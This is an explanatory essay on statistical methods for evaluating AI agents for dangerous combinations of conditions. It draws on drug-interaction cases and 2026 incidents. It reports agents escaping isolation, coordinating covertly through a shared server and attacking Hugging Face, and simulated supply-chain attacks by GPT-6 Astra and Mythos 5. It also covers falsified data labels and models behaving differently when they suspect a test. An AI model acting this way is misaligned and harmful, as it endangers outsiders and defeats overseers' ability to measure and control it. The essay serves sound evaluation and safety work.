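All these methods can vary only the factors on the evaluator's list. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent 100 times with the internet open and the filter off. An earlier user left a password in a shared folder that the agent can access in 2% of runs. In half of those runs, the agent uses the password to break into a stranger's server. The overall failure rate is 2% × 50% = 1%, so the chance of 100 runs without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

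More than a third of such tests would therefore find nothing wrong. After such a result, the evaluator could truthfully report an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for runs like those in the test. But a customer who keeps passwords in every shared folder would see the agent fail in half of its runs.

The failure is easy to catch if the password is on the list. An evaluator who puts the password in the folder every time has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs. If nobody thinks of the password, the evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and it might still look like a fluke.

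The problem is worse if the hidden factor comes with the task. Suppose 2% of possible tasks involve the password, and the evaluator picks ten tasks and runs each one ten times. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten tasks involves the password, in which case the evaluator will see no failures in the 100 runs.

Estimating the interaction between the internet and the filter doesn't identify the password as a cause, even though the password has some effect on the failure rates in the four conditions. It helps more to vary things that seem irrelevant, such as file names, the customer's language and what earlier users left on the machine, and to record them in every run. Fisher's advice to vary the other ingredients of an experiment is useful here for a new reason, which is that a test can't show the effect of a factor that never varies.

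### Threat models

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what they would need. Using one is the way to shorten the list that takes the least effort. If only 15 of the 190 pairs are part of a plausible way to carry out an attack, the evaluator can test all 15 in 885 runs.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a particular harm. The attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and an AI model can supply others. A state laboratory and a teenager start with different rungs, so the same model completes the ladder for one and not for the other. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, doesn't supply the centrifuges. The missing rungs suggest which factors an evaluator should combine with the model in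 a test.

A threat model can include only the risks its author thinks of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that threat models will probably overlook some risks, from malicious people and from AI systems acting on their own. For instance, a model trained partly on genetic data might spot a biological threat that no human expert has considered. The gap between what evaluators can imagine and what systems can do may also widen as systems improve.

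### Screening with rough interaction estimates

For combinations that a threat model doesn't single out, a rough estimate of the interactions can be worth the effort. In a screening design, the evaluator varies all the factors together and uses every run to estimate every effect. With 20 factors, the evaluator can estimate 20 main effects and 190 pairwise interactions from the same runs.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs unless one unknown pair of factors is present, which raises the rate to 21%. The evaluator does 250 runs, setting all 20 factors at random. Each interaction estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, which is far too large for a published result, but the evaluator only needs to rank the pairs. The dangerous pair has an interaction of 20 points, while the others average zero, so it will be among the 20 largest estimates about 98% of the time.

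The evaluator then tests those 20 pairs directly, with 59 runs each. The dangerous pair will fail about 12 times, and a harmless pair will usually fail once or not at all. The two stages take 250 + 1,180 = 1,430 runs, compared with 11,210 for testing all 190 pairs in the same way.

If all 190 pairs were harmless, nine or ten of them would still show a statistically significant interaction at the 5% level. An evaluator who treated the first stage as the final result would mistake these for dangerous pairs. In a two-stage search, each false alarm adds only 59 runs.

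Screening requires less testing than trying every pair directly, but it is less sensitive. If the dangerous pair caused failure in 5% of runs instead of 21%, it would rank in the top 20 less than half the time, while direct testing of every pair would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure from it. Screening works well for finding large interactions among many factors, but it can't reliably show that small ones are absent.

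Some evaluators may try to save more runs by estimating main effects first, then estimating interactions only among the factors with the largest main effects. Whether this works depends on how they vary the factors. In the extreme case, where the agent fails only with both factors present, an evaluator who changed one factor at a time would see no effect from either and drop both. If the evaluator varies them together at random, each has a main effect of 20 points, so the evaluator keeps both for the second stage.

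Other failures have no main effects even then. Suppose a misuse filter works in only one language, and the agent attacks strangers in 20% of runs when the customer's language doesn't match the filter's:

| | French filter | English filter |
|---|---|---|
| English customer | 20% | 0% |
| French customer | 0% | 20% |

Changing the customer from English to French lowers the failure rate by 20 points with a French filter and raises it by 20 points with an English one, so the average effect is zero. Changing the filter also has an average effect of zero. An evaluator who screened by main effects would therefore discard both factors, even though their interaction is 40 points.

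Estimating every pair's interaction would catch the language problem, but a similar three-factor pattern can leave every pair's average interaction at zero. Simpler three-factor failures do show up in the pairwise interactions and main effects. If an agent fails in 40% of runs when all three factors are present and never otherwise, each pair has an interaction of 20 percentage points, averaged over the third factor, and each factor has a main effect of 10 points.

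### Adversarial search

In an adversarial search, a person or a program repeatedly changes the conditions to try to cause a failure. The searcher keeps the changes that seem to help and builds on them instead of following a fixed plan. A human searcher can also introduce factors that nobody listed, such as a forged email from the agent's boss.

This works well when partial progress is visible. In the running example, opening the internet raises the failure rate from 1% to 6%, so the searcher keeps the internet open and tries something else. Turning off the filter then raises the rate to 14%. In the extreme case, neither change has an effect on its own, so a program that changed one factor at a time and looked only at failures would have nothing to guide it. A person reading the transcripts might do better by noticing that the agent looked for a way onto the internet and gave up when it found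 none.

The failure rates a search finds for the worst conditions are usually too high. Suppose the searcher tries 1,000 conditions with 20 runs each, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. Two or three conditions will probably have at least five failures by chance, an apparent rate of 25% or more. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst conditions and calculate their failure rates from the new runs only.

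A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the searcher may have been unskilled or unlucky. Evaluators can test the searcher by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent. Finding it doesn't prove that the searcher would find every real weakness, but failing to find it is a clear warning that the original search may have missed some.

### Monitoring after release

Customers will try combinations that no evaluator has thought of, and the hidden factors will appear in their use at real-world rates. CSIS says tests before release can't predict every risk or model every scenario. It recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require repeated evaluations, incident reports, audit logs and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

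Monitoring can reveal a failure only after it has happened to somebody, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. It also misses failures that leave no visible damage. It often shows how many failures occurred but not how often they occur, because nobody knows how many people used the system in the same condition.

Medicine has long experience with this kind of monitoring, because patients take far more drug combinations than trials could test. Statins, which lower cholesterol, in rare cases cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can be fatal. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* searched reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for other drugs that might make this side effect more likely. The search suggested several possible interactions, including with the stomach drug pantoprazole and the blood thinner clopidogrel. These are leads for further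 research, since a report that a patient took two drugs doesn't show that the combination caused the harm.

### Cerivastatin and fibrates

Cerivastatin was a statin that Bayer sold as Baycol. Some patients took it with a fibrate, another type of drug for blood fats. In 2004, Graham, Staffa and colleagues, in *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, used insurance claims from 11 American health plans to calculate how often patients went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis:

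| Treatment | Hospitalisations per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| Fibrate alone | 2.82 |
| Cerivastatin alone | 5.34 |
| Cerivastatin and a fibrate | 1,035 |

A person-year is one person taking the treatment for one year. Adding the separate effects predicts at most about 8 hospitalisations, but the rate with both drugs was more than 100 times as high, or about one patient in ten each year. The 95% interval is wide (389 to 2,117) because few patients took both drugs, but even the low end is nearly 50 times the additive prediction. Patients who took both drugs may have been less healthy than the others, but it is hard to believe this explains so large a difference.

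Tests of each drug alone could easily have missed the danger. At the rate for cerivastatin alone, there would have been about a 50% chance, or slightly less, of at least one case among 1,000 patients taking it for a year. Among 29 patients taking both drugs for a year, the chance would have been 95%. Doctors couldn't ethically run that trial to see who got hurt, but very little data on the right combination would have been needed to detect the danger.

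Testing a fibrate with a statin other than cerivastatin would not have revealed the problem either. Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch* gives a combined rate of 5.98 per 10,000 person-years for three other statins taken with a fibrate. Anyone who treated statins as one factor and averaged over them would have greatly underestimated the risk from cerivastatin.

Bayer could have listed the combination beforehand, because both drugs lower blood fats and some patients would predictably need both. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, but far fewer pairs treat the same patients. An evaluator of AI systems can likewise start with the combinations that customers are likely to create.

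Bayer had a more specific warning soon after it launched cerivastatin in 1998. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues reviewed the case in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004). BioCentury's *Researchers revisit Baycol withdrawal* (2004) reports their finding that internal documents suggested an interaction with the fibrate gemfibrozil within about 100 days of the launch. Bayer withdrew the drug in 2001. It was therefore possible to list the combination before release, and the company at least suspected the interaction for most of the time the drug was on sale.

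Reports of deaths also suggested that the combination was dangerous. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* notes that 12 of 31 patients who had reportedly died while taking cerivastatin were also taking gemfibrozil. That count is suspicious, but it doesn't give a rate. If 40% of all cerivastatin patients had been taking gemfibrozil, 12 of 31 would be about what we would expect by chance. Graham and colleagues could calculate rates because the insurance records also included patients who stayed well.

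### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on an evaluation called ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

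The conditions come from the same investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of them existed before the evaluation began on 8 July:

| Condition | What OpenAI or METR found | Could OpenAI have listed it by 8 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that may have no solution | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Yes, from earlier results |
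| A shared server | Agents installed software from one package repository and could leave messages there | Yes, agents had done so since 12 May |
| A route to the internet | Agents could make the repository send requests for them | Yes, an agent had done so on 26 May |
| A very persistent model | Agents using the most reasoning drove most of the incident | Partly, from its behaviour in training |
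| Customer safeguards missing | OpenAI did not apply its usual prompts, filters and action reviews | Yes |
| Monitoring missing | OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning | Yes |
| Unknown software flaws | Agents found new flaws in the repository and at Hugging Face | Not the particular flaws |

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that the unsolved tasks mattered. Part of the difference may be because an agent that can't solve its task works longer and so has more time to discover the board.

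OpenAI could therefore have listed most of the combination by early July. An evaluator could have written down "a server that every agent can write to" as a factor without knowing about the particular software flaws. Before May, making the list would have taken more imagination, because agents had not yet used the repository in this way.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI later rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, but its timeline gives 8 July for both the rebuilt repository and a new message board on it.

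Testing one agent at a time would have missed this failure no matter how many runs were included, because a lone agent has no other agent to exchange messages with. The number of agents running together is a factor that evaluators can easily forget to list.

The counts are also hard to turn into a failure rate. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but they were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. Neither figure comes from independent runs, because agents copied plans and took instructions from one another. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such observations as separate experiments. By that standard, the attack by 700 agents is close to a single observation of what a large group does in these conditions.

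To test the combination directly, an evaluator would have to run whole groups of agents and count the groups that attacked someone. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 59 groups without an attack, or 59,000 agents if each group had 1,000. Smaller groups would require fewer agents. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, but nobody knows whether a group of 50 would have attacked Hugging Face.

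OpenAI has since measured the effect of some of the missing safeguards. It tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using ChatGPT's prompt and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results concern a combination that OpenAI had already identified, so they don't show how well the same safeguards would work against one it hasn't yet identified.

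## When the combination cannot be produced in a test

An evaluator can know exactly which combination is dangerous and still have no way to run it. There are four common reasons:

- The capability doesn't exist yet. A developer may want to know what next year's model will do with open internet access and no filter, but nobody has trained that model.
- The test would itself do the harm. AISI could measure more precisely how often agents attack strangers by repeating its July runs on the live internet, but this would expose more strangers to attack.
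- The deployment is too large to reproduce. Some failures may need a million customers, or thousands of agents running side by side for months.
- The model has to believe that nobody is testing it. An evaluator can write a scenario that looks like ordinary use but can't make the model believe it.

A missing capability is a temporary problem, because the developer can test a new model that has it before release. The other problems last longer. More money makes it easier to reproduce a large deployment, but it doesn't make attacks on strangers acceptable, and the model may still detect that it is being tested.

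### Why the interaction needs the missing runs

When each factor is either on or off, an evaluator who can't run the joint condition can't use the interaction coefficient to calculate the joint rate. The coefficient is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, so estimating it requires the joint rate, p11.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example knows the other three rates exactly: 1% with neither factor and 6% with each factor alone. The coefficient is then the joint rate, p11, minus 11 points. It could be anywhere from −11 points, if the joint rate is 0%, to +89 points, if it is 100%. Every value in this range fits the three known rates equally well, so more runs of each factor alone would not narrow it.

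Statistical software may still produce a prediction. In a regression, the interaction term is the product of the two factors, and without any joint runs that product is zero in every row of the data. Most programs drop the term and fit the model without it. The prediction is then the no-interaction figure, which is 11%, about 29% or 36% depending on the scale the evaluator chose.

If the agent never fails with either factor alone, the coefficient equals the failure rate with both factors present, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the extreme case it is 40%. An evaluator could run that agent 10,000 times with each factor alone and get the same results as for an agent that never fails, even with both factors present.

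Some knowledge of how the factors work can narrow the range, but often only by raising its lower limit. If adding a factor never prevents a failure, the joint rate in the running example must be at least 6%. This assumption doesn't provide an upper limit, which a release decision needs.

Testing smaller combinations has the same weakness. With three factors, testing every pair does not determine the three-way coefficient. An evaluator who assumes it is zero will predict a joint failure rate of 0% for any agent that fails only when all three factors are present.

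### Extrapolating from half strength

The one way around this is to test the factors at weaker levels, which is possible only when they have intermediate levels. For example, an evaluator might be able to give the agent access to half the internet, or have the filter check every second action. If the failure rate changes with strength in a known way, these tests can predict the rate at full strength.

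The simplest assumption that allows for an interaction is a product model. Write a and b for the strengths of the two factors, from 0 to 1:

p(a,b) = p00 + αa + βb + γab

Here α and β are the separate effects at full strength and γ is the interaction coefficient. With both factors at half strength, each separate effect is half as large and the interaction is a quarter as large. Solving for the rate at full strength gives

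p11 = p00 − 2p(½,0) − 2p(0,½) + 4p(½,½)

In the running example, the separate effects are 5 points each and the interaction is 3 points, so the calculation is:

| Condition | Failure rate | Multiplier | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| A at half strength | 3.5% | −2 | −7 |
| B at half strength | 3.5% | −2 | −7 |
| Both at half strength | 6.75% | 4 | 27 |
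| Predicted joint rate | | | 14 |

The prediction is correct, but it takes a lot of runs. Multiplying a rate by 4 multiplies its variance by 16. If every run has the same variance s² and each condition gets a quarter of the N runs, the variance of the prediction is

(4s²/N) × (1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 100s²/N

A direct test has a variance of s²/N, so the extrapolation needs 100 times as many runs for the same precision. The best allocation divides the runs in the ratio 1:2:2:4, matching the multipliers, and reduces this to 81 times. In the running example, fewer extra runs are needed because outcomes vary less when failure rates are low. A standard error of 2 points takes about 8,400 runs at the best allocation, 28 times the 300 a direct test needs.

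The cost depends heavily on how close to full strength the evaluator can get. These figures assume equal variances and the best allocation:

| Highest strength tested | Runs compared with a direct test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 times |
| 75% | 7.7 times |
| 50% | 81 times |
| 25% | 2,401 times |

With three factors at half strength, the cost rises from 81 to 729 times, because each additional factor multiplies it by nine.

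Finding an upper bound takes far fewer runs than making an estimate. Under the product model, if neither factor alone lowers the failure rate, the joint rate is at most four times the rate with both factors at half strength. An evaluator who does 239 runs at half strength and sees no failures can conclude that the rate there is below 1.25%, and therefore that the joint rate is below 5%. A direct test would take 59 runs with no failures, so the upper bound requires about four times as many runs as a direct test, while an estimate requires 81 times as many.

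All of this depends on the product model, which might be wrong for ordinary reasons. Suppose an attack has five steps, and halving the strength of both factors halves the chance of completing each step. A joint rate of 40% at full strength then falls to 40%/32, or 1.25%, at half strength. If neither factor alone ever causes a failure, the formula predicts a rate of 4 × 1.25% = 5% at full strength, eight times too low.

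A threshold beyond the tested range is worse. If the agent fails only when both factors are above 60% strength, the evaluator will see no failures at half strength and predict a joint failure rate of zero. More runs at half strength would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Testing a few intermediate levels can reveal a curve within the tested range, but it can't rule out a sudden rise in failures just beyond it.

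Capabilities may rise this suddenly between one model and the next. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that weren't cut short, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Extrapolating from Sol's success rate would have given a prediction of zero successes. Sol's partial progress might have been a better guide. The jump in success rate also doesn't prove that the underlying skills jumped.

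Developers' safety policies often depend on early warnings of this kind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes the usual assumption that weaker "precursor" capabilities will appear long enough before the dangerous ones for the developer to prepare. But the gap could be shorter than the time between two rounds of testing, or both capabilities could arrive together if the same improvement in training produces them.

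### Ranking the substitutes

Toxicologists have a similar problem with chemical mixtures, because people encounter far more combinations than anyone can test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on this in 1986 and supplemented it in 2000. Under the guidance, assessors should first look for data on the mixture itself. If there are none, they should use data on a sufficiently similar mixture, with much the same components in much the same proportions, and otherwise data on the separate components.

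Components rank last because using them requires an assumption about how they combine. A common method is to divide the exposure to each chemical by the level considered safe and add the results. If people get half the safe level of one chemical and 70% of the safe level of another, the total is 1.2. A total above 1 is a cause for concern, even if each chemical is below its own limit. The method assumes the doses add up, which is reasonable for chemicals that harm the body in the same way. But it may badly underestimate the risk if one chemical makes the other more toxic.

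The same order makes sense for AI systems. Testing the joint condition is best, followed by testing a proxy, which is a condition that stands in for one evaluators can't test. Tests of each factor alone are the weakest evidence. It is hard to decide whether a proxy is similar enough, because evaluators may not know which details of a scenario affect a model's behaviour, whereas a chemist can list what is in two mixtures.

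It helps to work out whether each known difference between the proxy and the real condition raises or lowers the failure rate in the proxy. If they all raise it, the proxy's rate is an upper limit on the real one, and a low result is reassuring. Zero Energy has differences in both directions, so success there is neither an upper nor a lower limit on success against a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and a faulty router setting let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to work towards. Both made the agents more likely to succeed. But AISI says that the agents could have done better with bigger budgets, better tools or a human guiding them.

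### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

After the July incident, AISI needed a way to measure, without putting strangers at risk, how often a model would attack them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting evaluation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult hacking challenge and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. In most scenarios, the agent starts with a summary of its earlier attempts, all of which failed.

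The scenarios were entirely simulated. Whenever the agent ran a command, another language model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, wrote the output that the command might have produced. The researchers ran each scenario five times with a limit of 200 turns and with the cyber classifiers off, so the results apply to the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider's project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates may be too low even for the simulation, because some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account.

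OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model on 3 September, reports a much lower result from AISI, 60 of 499 runs (12%). Souly and colleagues explain that the system card used an early version of the evaluation, in which the model could more easily notice that the environment was fake. AISI then made the simulation more realistic. For example, Opus 5 got tools to calculate details it had been getting wrong, and had to redo any output that the agent had caught as inaccurate. The 29.2% comes from this improved version, which AISI published on 28 September.

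A later AISI report, the investigation of the July incident by Järviniemi and colleagues, used the same evaluation to compare eight models. Together, the three documents contain six rates for Astra:

| Version | Scenarios and instructions | Astra's attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| System card | All scenarios, usual instructions | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| System card | Internet more clearly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
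| September report | All scenarios, usual instructions | 29.2% |
| September report | Ten worst scenarios, usual instructions | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| September report | Ten worst scenarios, anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Incident investigation | All scenarios, usual instructions | 32% |

One added sentence, an instruction that anything not listed is out of scope, cut the attack rate in the worst scenarios from 52% to 8%. A developer can use that result without knowing what the rates would be on the real internet, but doing so assumes that the sentence would help about as much there.

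The main reason to doubt all these rates is that Astra often noticed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. If Astra attacks only targets it believes are fake, the simulation greatly overstates the danger. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the behaviour.

Several findings count against dismissing the results. If spotting the simulation were the main cause of the attacks, making it more realistic should have lowered the attack rate, but the rate more than doubled. This is weak evidence, because AISI changed several things between the versions. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its reasons for calling the environment fake were wrong. In one run, it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters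 and took the error as a sign that the string was fabricated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people after stating that they were part of the exercise, so a model's claim that its target is fake does not reliably show that it would spare a real one.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this mistaken claim led Mythos 5 to attack. They took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation. The more of this information they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3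 of 25 runs.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to switching the model's belief on and off. It suggests that giving Mythos 5 better information about its target would not have been enough to stop it. But the researchers changed what the model read, and nobody can directly check what it believed. They left Astra out because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation.

### Simulating a large deployment

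The system card also describes a much larger simulation of Astra in everyday use, with harmless tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged, had Astra produce a new final turn, and used a language model to imitate the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

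Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks (0.135%). Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, assuming the flags are independent. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would have meant that the misbehaviour was part of a broader plan. If the monitor misses no such cases, finding none in 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound of about 55 per million tasks. A product that handles a million tasks a day could therefore still have dozens of these cases each day.

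To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a language model pairs of original and simulated runs and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for perfect imitations. That is fairly good, but the method assumes that failures depend on the current task and the conversation so far. It would miss failures that build up over Astra's own earlier turns or that need hundreds of agents exchanging messages. OpenAI cautions that its staff use Codex differently from outside customers, and treats the result mainly as a signal about risks inside the company.

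### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises or suspects that it is being evaluated, can raise or lower its failure rate. A model that thinks its target is fake may attack more freely, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave better than in ordinary use.

According to the card, good behaviour in a test may not reflect how well aligned a model is, and careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that nothing in the environment is real. When a model reasons during a run about how it will be graded, the card suggests treating the result much like one from a test whose questions had leaked into the training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

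In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. This awareness can't explain why Astra received fewer flags than Sol. Astra might have behaved perfectly in all of those runs only because it suspected a test, but correcting for that would only raise its rate of serious flags from 0.063% to about 0.069%, still roughly half of Sol's. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol.

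Awareness of being evaluated was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

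Apollo's caution makes sense because a model may not write down every suspicion. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in half of its runs, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is twice the measured rate, or 0.34% instead of 0.17%. If it suspects a test in 99% of runs but mentions this in only half, the rate is 17%. Nobody knows which case is closer to Astra's. The card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so the share of runs with a stated suspicion probably understates how often Astra suspects a test.

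The same problem makes Anthropic's recent progress hard to interpret. In AISI's supply-chain evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

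Comparisons between models within one simulation can be unreliable, like the rates themselves, because two reasonable tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges behind the Hugging Face incident, and planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's evaluation, Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. In both tests, the cyber safeguards were off and the agent had a very hard task with a forbidden way around it. A developer who ran only one of these tests could get a clear but mistaken idea of which model stays within limits more reliably.

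### Giving a model the missing property

When a capability doesn't exist yet, an evaluator can sometimes supply it. For example, the evaluator can give a working exploit to an agent that can't write one, along with open internet access and no filter, in a contained copy of the network. The failure rate measures how often this agent misuses the ability. Using that rate to predict the next model's behavior assumes that a model able to write its own exploits would make the same choices as one that was given them. A more capable model may be more careful, or better at finding excuses to use an exploit.

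Retraining a copy of the model is another way to add a property. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before its release to find out what attackers could make it do. This was a fairly good proxy for a real attack because attackers would have to use much the same methods. But a capability that arises from ordinary training on a larger scale may come with other changes that retraining a copy doesn't reproduce.

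Retraining also needs examples, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Retraining therefore works better for known skills that a model lacks than for abilities beyond those of any expert.

Results for a disposition, such as a willingness to attack strangers, need more careful reading. Suppose a developer trains a copy of the agent to attack whenever it can, and the filter stops 95% of its attempts. This is useful evidence about the filter if the copy attacks in much the same way as a model that became dangerous by accident. It doesn't show how often the original agent would attack, because the developer trained the copy to attack. Attacks could get through in anywhere from no runs, if the original never tries, to one run in 20, if it tries in every run.

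### Arguing that a necessary ingredient is missing

A developer can also argue that the failure is impossible because something it requires is absent. Only this substitute can set an upper limit on the joint rate without a test that resembles the joint condition. If an agent can't attack anyone without writing a working exploit, the share of runs in which it attacks successfully can't exceed the share in which it writes one. If it writes no working exploit in 299 runs on suitable tasks, the evaluator could conclude that both rates are below 1%.

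This is consistent with the earlier point that zero failure rates for each factor alone are compatible with any joint rate. Those rates come from runs without one of the factors, so they can't show what happens when both are present. Here the evaluator shows that the agent to be deployed lacks one factor, and has a separate reason to think the failure can't happen without that factor.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They argue that a model that fails their tests of two prerequisite abilities is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

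Arguments like this assume that the ingredient is necessary. An agent that can't write an exploit might download one, get one from another agent, or talk an employee into revealing a password. These arguments also assume that the limit still holds over as many attempts as the agent will have. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

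The most fragile assumption is that the tests would have found the ability if it existed. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. A later research project, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it then exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An argument based on the 5% result would have been wrong even though the model had not changed. A model can also pick up a missing skill while it works, from documents it reads or from its own failed attempts.

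A time limit can have the same effect. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs of Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures, and the model's ability would have looked much less reliable than it was.

When the failure consists of several steps, an evaluator can also stop the test before the harmful step. The share of runs that reach the last harmless step is an upper limit on the share that would end in harm, but this limit can be too high to be useful. In AISI's simulation, every model frequently investigated an outsider as a possible target, which harms nobody, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. A developer who judged the models by how often they investigated outsiders would have had to reject all eight.

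An argument that a model lacks a necessary ingredient applies only to the model tested, with the tools available at the time. Before GPT-6 Astra, a developer could reasonably have argued that OpenAI's models couldn't break into a network like Zero Energy, and Sol's failures would have supported this. The claim stopped being true with the next model, so a developer who relies on such an argument has to repeat the tests for every new model and whenever someone finds a better way to use an old one.
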